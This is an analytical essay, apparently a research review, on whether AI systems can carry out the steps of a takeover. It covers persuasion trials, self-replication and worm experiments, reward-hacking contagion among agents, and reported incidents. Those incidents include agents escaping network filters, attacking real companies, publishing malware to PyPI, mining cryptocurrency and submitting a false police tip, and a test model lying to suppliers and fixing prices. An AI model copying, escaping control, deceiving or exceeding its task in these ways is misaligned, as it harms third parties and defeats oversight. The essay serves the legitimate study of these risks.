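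The theorem also assumes a world with finitely many situations, in which the agent sees everything relevant, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any situation to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible failure, such as the deletion of every copy of an AI. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random artificial world with 20 situations and five actions, and recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and to less general agents.

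Both sides of the dispute can use this result. If agents can reliably finish varied, long software tasks, they probably have a good model of how software behaves, contrary to LeCun's general claim about language models. But Richens and colleagues also conclude that training an agent to succeed across a domain is at least as hard as learning how that domain works. If nobody can learn how a domain works in advance, the agent has to learn as it goes, no faster than the world responds. Skill with software therefore does not guarantee a good model of bankers or generals. The theorem also does not show that an agent plans ahead using the model contained in its choices.

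The best contrary evidence comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model, of the same general type as language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law should have done this easily, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on the data the researchers used.

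The researchers found a similar weakness in models trained on the board game Othello. The models tended to treat different positions as alike when they allowed the same next moves, even though the games would later go differently. This shortcut was good enough for predicting legal moves. A language model trained on accounts of fraud might likewise learn what usually comes next in them without learning why a bank's security staff respond as they do.

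These findings do not contradict the theorem, because Vafa and colleagues trained their models to predict the next item in a sequence, not to reach goals with many stages. Predicting orbits does not require knowledge of forces, but a model that used a wrong law of gravity to steer a spacecraft to a series of planets would soon go off course. Current agents have had both kinds of training, so they may have shallow rules for tasks described only in their training text and a proper model of tasks they were trained to carry out.

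Engineers can also use a language model directly as a world model. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes WebDreamer, a system in which a language model writes out what would happen after each of several possible clicks on a website before the agent chooses one. This worked substantially better than reacting to each page in turn. The predictions became much less accurate as the system looked further ahead, because each one builds on the last. As with the steps of a plan, independent chances multiply, so a forecast that is right 95 percent of the time at each step is right throughout 20 steps only about 36 percent of the time.

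An agent can limit this problem by checking the real result after each action and forecasting again from there. That works well on a website, where the next page shows what the click did. An AI hiding on a rented server would see the results of its own commands, but the operator might read its logs and switch it off before it noticed.

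## Experiments on whether AI systems can carry out the steps

Researchers can learn what a model can do more directly by having it try a step in a harmless setting. They have tested most of the steps in the takeover scenarios this way, with large, careful trials of persuasion and self-copying but almost none of bribery. In nearly all of these tests, the researchers tell the model what to do, so the results show whether it can take the step but reveal little about whether it would do so unprompted.

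### Money

Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, is a simulated vending-machine business. A model starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. One person is a weak basis for comparison, and Claude's worst run ended with less than the starting $500. Some models misread a delivery date and never recovered.

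Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a year and added suppliers who overcharge or cheat. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, a record at the time, though Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. At $3 per GPU per hour, $8,000 would rent one GPU for less than four months.

The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised customers refunds that it never sent, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version where several models ran competing businesses, it proposed common prices to its rivals, and they raised their prices together. The simulated customers had no police or regulator to complain to, so the test could not show whether the model would have got away with this. The model in the Magma story also turns to crime because someone asked it to make a profit.

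Real customers are harder to handle than simulated ones. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, with people doing the physical work. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because employees talked Claude into giving them discounts.

Models have done better at finding flaws in financial software. In December 2025 Anthropic published a test based on smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically. The researchers collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and had ten models attack copies of them in a simulator. At least one model succeeded on 207 (51 percent). Two models then searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and running just one of the two models cost $3,476. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the result shows that it is much easier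 to find a new way to steal than to find a profitable one.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main trials, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a £1,000 prize.

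The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, those debaters still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things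 up.

Persuasion is one of the steps with the most human precedents, but the AI won by working at machine speed, which has no human precedent. A precedent can therefore show that a step is possible but be a poor guide to how well an AI would do it.

A plotter usually needs people to act as well as agree. In another of the trials, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. However, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, it found that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, so the system that is best at changing opinions may not be the best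 at getting people to act.

The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity trial, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI would therefore need to stay in regular contact with a proxy who had to keep a secret for a year.

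Everyone in these trials had agreed to the conversation and was paid for it. The same was true of much of the earlier evidence, including *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

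Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI sways a whole population, but it matters less for recruitment. An AI looking for one helpful data-centre technician could write to thousands and continue only with those who reply. However, none of these trials asked anyone to risk prison, and people's willingness to give away 21 pence of someone else's money is weak evidence of what they would do if they had something to lose.

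### Proxies and bribery

Experiments on whether AI systems can hire people are few and small. In the best known, in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested an early version of GPT-4. The model messaged a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model said it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. A researcher operated the website for the model, and the task took the worker a minute. The test showed that a model could invent a cover story, but not that it could manage an employee.

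Tests of blackmail have a different gap, because they measure whether a model is willing to blackmail someone but not whether the blackmail would work. In the tests described earlier, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers, but the engineers were fictional and the test ended once the model had sent its threat. A real engineer might give in, go to the police, or pretend to give in while colleagues disconnect the machine.

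No published trial seems to have had an AI offer a real person a bribe that would be risky to accept. An ethics board would be very unlikely to approve one in a real workplace. Economists have studied corruption for decades with a safer method, the bribery game. Players pay each other small sums of real money for favours that hurt a third player, and they risk being caught and fined by the organisers. Replacing the player who offers the bribe with a model would show whether players in the official's role trust a machine to keep a corrupt promise, just as Mir Jafar had to decide whether to trust Clive to keep his.

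### Networks and industrial equipment

Attacks on computer networks are much easier to test, because researchers can build a network for the purpose. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a simulated company network of 33 machines, planted common security flaws in it, and released a worm controlled by a language model small enough to run on a single GPU. In 15 week-long runs without any human help, the worm on average took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62 percent of the network.

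This worm worked out a separate approach for each machine, whereas Morris's worm relied on a few fixed flaws. It also ran its model on the GPUs it captured and let weaker machines send queries to those GPUs, so it did not depend on any AI company. The researchers gave it no means of hiding, partly to limit the danger of the work. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the long, undetected occupation that most of the scenarios require.

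The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on a harder simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. It did not complete a smaller simulation of an industrial plant because it got stuck among the office computers and hardly reached the industrial equipment. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

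None of these tests requires a model to keep a power station supplied and staffed for a month against the wishes of the station's owners. There is also no historical precedent for doing this part of the step remotely.

### Self-copying

RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure self-copying in parts. It divided the task into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copy running. On 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous because a model can meet it by succeeding only 7 percent of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52), and an escaped AI that sets off an alarm on its first attempt may not be able to try again.

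A year later, the research organisation Palisade tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model had to break into a server, copy a model's weights to it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The table excludes runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Gained full control of the server | Started a working copy |
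|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 58% | 33% |

Only the two Qwen models were copying themselves. Anthropic does not give Claude access to its own weights, so the Claude models installed a copy of Qwen instead. The 81 percent figure is therefore for installing someone else's model, which engineers do every day. To do what Sable does, a frontier model would also have to steal its own weights and find much more powerful computers.

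The copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs on the first server, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Each later stage started from a saved successful copy. If the three rates are independent, about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed at all three stages in a row. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B nevertheless completed such a run in 2 hours and 41 minutes, on rented servers in four countries. Air and colleagues treat this run as a demonstration, and one success is not enough to usefully estimate how often such runs would work.

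Security experts object that the servers were far too easy to hack. They had one simple flaw each and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the model where to find them. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would attract attention.

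Air and colleagues accept the first criticism but have a partial answer to the second. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a company typically needs ten days to notice an intruder. A bank would probably find the transfer strange, but the suitable GPUs are at AI companies, which might not.

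Smaller models could run in many more places, and Zhou and Freeman's study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), looked at cheap household devices. It found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), it had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model to eight machines on an isolated network, and it reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

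These tests were also simplified by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) argue that the experiments did not show self-replication, because the controlling model ran somewhere else. They are right about GLM-5.2, which was spreading a smaller and less capable model rather than itself. The Qwen runs do meet the definition, because a model copied its own weights and the copy carried on the work.

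Zhou and Freeman also showed that a copy hiding in people's homes would run slowly. They spread a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes that cost $55 each, setting it up by hand. 华尔街见闻 reports that it ran at 0.39 tokens a second. If a token counts as a word, that is about an eighth of the speed of the person in the Sable calculation, who thinks 200 words a minute. Such a copy would be very hard to find and switch off, but it would lack the speed that helped AI systems beat the debaters.

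### Coordination

The largest study of how bad behaviour spreads among agents, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), examines cheating. It covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed to report such a problem and not to rig their code to pass.

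Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then let agents open a file that showed their teammates' earlier work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

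In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one cheater, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent.

Vaid's agents were more like drivers who speed up when they see others speeding than like conspirators, who have to agree on a goal, divide the work, rely on each other's parts and keep quiet. The agents didn't need to do any of this, because each could pass the test alone and gained nothing from a teammate's success. Most of the experiments had no live partner, since Vaid had planted the cheat in the file. The agents also made no attempt to keep the habit going, and all 3,055 followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

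The price-fixing in Vending-Bench is a better example of joint planning. The models exchanged offers, and each profited from the deal only if the others kept to it. But a cartel has to agree on little more than a price, and the simulation had no regulator, so the models had no reason to hide their messages from one.

Vaid's results bear more directly on whether copies of an AI would stay loyal. Agents with identical weights behaved in opposite ways depending on what they had read, which supports the earlier doubt about plots that rely on every copy reaching the same decision. A single honest agent could also change the outcome. In one experiment, a cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 when one honest agent posted a warning and 2 when there were two warnings. Once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, however, 82 percent of agents cheated despite warnings,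 so an informer among the copies would need to speak up early.

### Long plans and active opponents

TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* tracks dangerous capabilities and argues that takeover scenarios become possible once AI systems have all of them. This is a reasonable claim about what is conceivable, but tests of single steps give much less information about how likely a whole plan is to work.

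Testers usually prepare a clean starting point for each step, but a plotter has to start with whatever the last step left behind. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the first server in 30 runs. It was then supposed to start a second agent to do the copying and give it the passwords, but it started one in only 15 of those runs. All nine runs in which the second agent obtained the weights produced a working copy. The model lost more runs at the handover than at any other point, which separate scores for hacking and installing would not have shown.

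Models are getting better at long tasks. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, such a model would complete a task ten times as long in one attempt out of 1,024. That is probably too pessimistic, at least for software, because agents notice and correct many of their own mistakes.

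The larger problem is that almost nobody in these experiments fights back. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Real defenders learn from failed attempts, as Binance did when it replaced its engineer's computer, and they can choose where the next encounter takes place. The debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited opposed the AI only by competing for the same listeners. They could not warn listeners about the AI or end its conversations with them.

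Tests can greatly overstate how well AI persuades people in practice. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, AI lost nearly all of its persuasive effect when it had to wait for the subject to come up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion is one of the few tasks without a clear right answer for which test results can be compared with what happens outside the tests. Tadepalli finds that the results have not carried over. The same could be true of bribing officials or managing proxies, for which there are no good test results.

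### Do human precedents help a model?

No published experiment seems to have compared how well AI systems carry out steps that people have taken and equally difficult steps that nobody has. Existing results offer some indirect evidence, but it is mixed.

The Palisade table gives LeCun only weak support. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 always managed the break-in, for which court records and security manuals contain many examples, but it almost never got a copy running. Nine months later Opus 4.6 succeeded at both, although no human plotter had supplied a new example in the meantime. The tasks also differed in difficulty, because the researchers had deliberately made the break-in easy, while the copying involved moving a huge file and setting up software that often fails for people too.

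The smart contract test comes closer to a fair comparison. Thieves robbed 34 of the contracts only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about those thefts. Three of the newest models together succeeded on 19 of the 34, or 56 percent. The rate for the whole collection was similar, at 51 percent, although it came from a different group of models. This suggests that a model does not need a record of the particular theft, though it may still need records of similar ones. Programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake, and the new thefts probably resembled old ones.

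Guan and colleagues' worm read security notices while it was running, which let it exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. A missing precedent is therefore less of an obstacle if somebody publishes the necessary information later and the AI has an internet connection. In the test on household devices, notes that one generation of copies left for the next raised the success rate from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent, according to 华尔街见闻. An AI could create its own precedents in this way if its early failures did not get it caught.

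### A direct test

A better experiment would pair tasks of equal difficulty and vary only whether the model had read about someone completing them. Researchers could invent 20 harmless tasks in a simulated economy with its own banks, licensing offices and courts, so that ordinary training text would not describe how to do them. They would then write a detailed account of a person succeeding at each task.

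The experimenters would then train one copy of a model on the accounts of the first ten tasks and another on the accounts of the other ten. Both copies would also receive the same general description of the economy. Each task would then have a precedent for only one copy, so differences in difficulty between tasks would cancel out. Baines and colleagues' ship experiment used invented documents in a similar way, but it measured whether models obeyed rules rather than whether they could carry out a plan.

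If a precedent raised the success rate from 50 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 390 attempts with precedents and 390 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so adding tasks would help more than adding attempts at each task.

The second stage would join five tasks into a chain. The model would get one attempt, and each task would start from the result of the previous one. An opponent would see some of the traces the model left and could freeze accounts or change the rules. One group of models would be given descriptions of the five tasks and of somebody completing the whole chain. A second group would be given only separate descriptions of the tasks, and a third would be given no descriptions. The second group matters most because it resembles an AI attempting a takeover, which would have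 historical precedents for many of the steps but none for the whole sequence.

Suppose models in the middle group complete each task 80 percent of the time when they attempt it on its own against the same opponent. If the tasks are independent and moving from one to the next adds no difficulty, the models should complete all five in sequence 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). A result of 10 percent would mean that LeCun's objection applies to the transitions between tasks, even for a model that can carry out every step. A result of 50 percent would mean that success at one task makes success at the next more likely.

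Human teams should attempt the same chains of steps with the same documents, because people also lose track of long plans, and a model that did badly at moving from one step to the next might still do better than they did. The opponent should also be human, even though this would make every attempt slower and more expensive, because a programmed banker can respond only in ways its designers thought of.

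## Records of AI systems in use

Outside planned experiments, AI systems have dealt with companies, officials and job-seekers who never agreed to take part. To compare these cases with the scenarios, we have to ask who chose the goal and who chose the method. In some cases a person chose both and used the AI as a tool, while in others a person set the task and the AI chose methods that nobody had approved. The AI in the Magma story starts out in the second group, since people told it to make a profit but not to rob a bank. Sable and Agent-4 have aims of their own, and a real case of an AI pursuing its own aims would be much stronger evidence for their scenarios.

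### Hiring people

In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people. An agent can search for workers, post a task and pay for it without using a web page built for people.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them (32.7 percent). Two coders independently judged whether each task raised a security concern, then sorted those that did into six classes of abuse. Their agreement was 0.86 for the first step and 0.81 for the second, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The six classes were opening accounts in bulk, impersonating someone at work, gathering information about places or people, inflating social media followings, helping get past login checks,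 and collecting referral bonuses dishonestly.

The six classes contain 35 entries, but the paper counts 51 abusive tasks in its test of automatic screening, so the share of abuse was between 11 and 17 percent. This share is not unusual for such a site. People were buying these services from strangers long before AI agents could, and Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace, involved abuse.

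A person may have thought of a task that software posted, since people can use the same connection with a simple script or approve each task before the agent posts it. The busiest software account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but does not show who chose the goal. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body," which its owner may have meant as a joke. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7 percent a lower bound because an agent operating a web browser would look like a person, but it is a lower bound on software activity, not on AI acting on its own initiative.

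Semafor describes a clearer case, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. People had chosen the goal, but the agent apparently decided on its own to hire someone.

Few people seem to have found work on the site. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, workers had filled between 0.8 and 2.4 percent of the 12,049 places on offer, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a task, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) relays complaints that human founders were closely managing supposedly autonomous agents to promote their own AI companies. Tani told reporters that people had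 completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if that is right, it is less than one job for every 100 of the roughly 590,000 registered workers.

These figures are discouraging for workers but less so for an AI that needs proxies. Half the tasks in the sample drew 29 or more applications, so willing people were easy to find. Applicants also had no good way to tell who was hiring them. The site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including the posters of all 99 tasks submitted by software.

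### Spying, extortion and advertising

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. The attackers chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security firm. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

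Security researchers complained that the report left out the technical traces, such as network addresses and malware samples, that would have let others check it. They also pointed out that the attackers relied on widely available hacking tools, so it was unclear how much the AI had added. LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The company also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

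LeCun's point about motive is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the campaign was invented. The report includes details that make Claude look less impressive. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. The share of the work Claude did is also a poor measure of its independence, since a general's staff may do 90 percent of the work of a military campaign without any say in which country to invade.

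Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them by threatening to publish it. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take, how much to demand and how to word the threats. The victims were real, unlike the engineers in the blackmail tests, but a person had decided to commit the crime.

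People also directed the largest known use of AI in propaganda. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that spending to promote such ads grew more than 3,000-fold from 2024 to the November 2026 US midterm elections. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90 percent of the ads. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

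The growth started from a low base, since it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. The total measures what campaigns paid to show the ads, not how many votes the ads changed, and it covers everything from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate. Such ads would most likely help a takeover by making concealment easier, because one more AI-made video from an unknown sponsor attracts little attention when campaigns routinely publish them without a label.

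### Agents that went beyond their tests

In the laboratory incidents of 2026, AI systems chose their own methods for tasks that people had set. The most serious incident began in July with cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked some of the company's own systems. They also broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four services that OpenAI did not name.

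Two researchers from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they pursued goals together that none could have achieved alone.

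OpenAI had asked these agents to practise hacking, as LeCun rightly says, but it had not asked them to find a way to communicate, so the incident is the best evidence so far about coordination among copies. OpenAI's agents worked together on an attack, while Vaid's only imitated each other's cheating. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, remarks that readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose". The comparison with fiction is limited, because the agents cooperated for days, while the copies in most of the scenarios have to cooperate for months or years.

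Anthropic examined four smaller intrusions in a September assessment. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, which wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. An unreleased research model first convinced itself that it was working on a replica of the whole internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake. In most reruns from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking.

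The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Claude Mythos 5, though the Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

A less serious escape happened at OpenAI on 20 September. An agent in training was assigned to find information. When it couldn't reach a search engine directly, it exploited a gap in the network filter that OpenAI had built to contain it and contacted a public chatbot. It did little harm and was apparently still looking for information. Automatic monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*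 (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to the company's later statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In one, Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

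Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. That is believable, because no one has identified a purpose the tip served. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates all these cases as much less severe than the earlier intrusions. Most of the other cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

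### Money and computers that nobody told the AI to get

A persistent agent can end up looking for money. In one of the four intrusions that Anthropic examined, Claude Mythos 5 wanted to upload a malicious program to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address, and getting one required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the program. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database.

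This is probably the best-documented case of an AI combining several takeover steps. The model looked for money, set up an account, spread malicious software, obtained credentials and broke into a company, and most of these steps made the next one possible. It also changed its plan when it could not pay, which is evidence that agents can do more than reproduce a plan from start to finish. However, it could recover from that failure because nobody was hunting for it.

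Mythos 5 was still trying to find a hidden piece of data, the goal of the exercise, and repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially took these statements largely at face value, then reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness combined with biased reasoning, and found no sign of a goal beyond the task. An AI can therefore carry out a chain of harmful steps without having power as a goal.

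Agents have also used other people's computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face launched some of their attacks from a customer's computer on the cloud platform Modal, as a human criminal would. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the customer had left open an interface through which anyone on the internet could run code. The agents did not pay for the computer or need to break into Modal itself. No public account describes them installing their own weights on it.

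The connection with the assigned task was weaker in a case at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of an agent called ROME, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers traced it to the agent, which had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. Its instructions called for neither. The paper gives few details and doesn't report how much the agent mined or whose wallet would have received the coins. The agent may have been trying to make money, or it may have happened upon a common use of spare GPUs. Either way, this case comes closest to a system acquiring money unprompted, but nobody has reported that the agent tried to spend any.

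### What the records leave out

Public records seem to contain no confirmed case of an AI stealing its own weights and running them beyond its developer's reach. They also seem to contain no case of an AI bribing an official on its own initiative, taking over a power station, building a new weapon or sabotaging a rival AI to protect itself. No AI is known to have combined several steps of a takeover for its own ends. Mythos 5 combined several for an exercise, and ROME's mining apparently led to no further steps.

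There have been rumours of self-copying. In September 2026 the American politician Andrew Yang relayed an anonymous laboratory chief's view that the agents in the July incident might have left instructions on forums and websites for copying themselves. OpenAI has not confirmed this, 北京商报 reports. OpenAI did publish experiments in which a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent because each agent that read it included it in its own output, but it observed this only in simulations. The agents also copied a piece of text rather than a model, so the instruction depended on other people's agents to act on it.

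The absence of a known case is weak evidence, because most public information comes from companies describing their own systems. Victims often can't report a break-in because they haven't noticed it. Two of the companies that Claude broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报. Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and Bot Mutiny notes that Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal asked.

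A company may also fail to find its own incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three intrusions, but missed one from January. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. In July it described the three intrusions largely as operational failures, but in September it also blamed misalignment. Public databases can preserve the earlier account. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) still lists three organisations and attributes the breaches to badly configured test environments.

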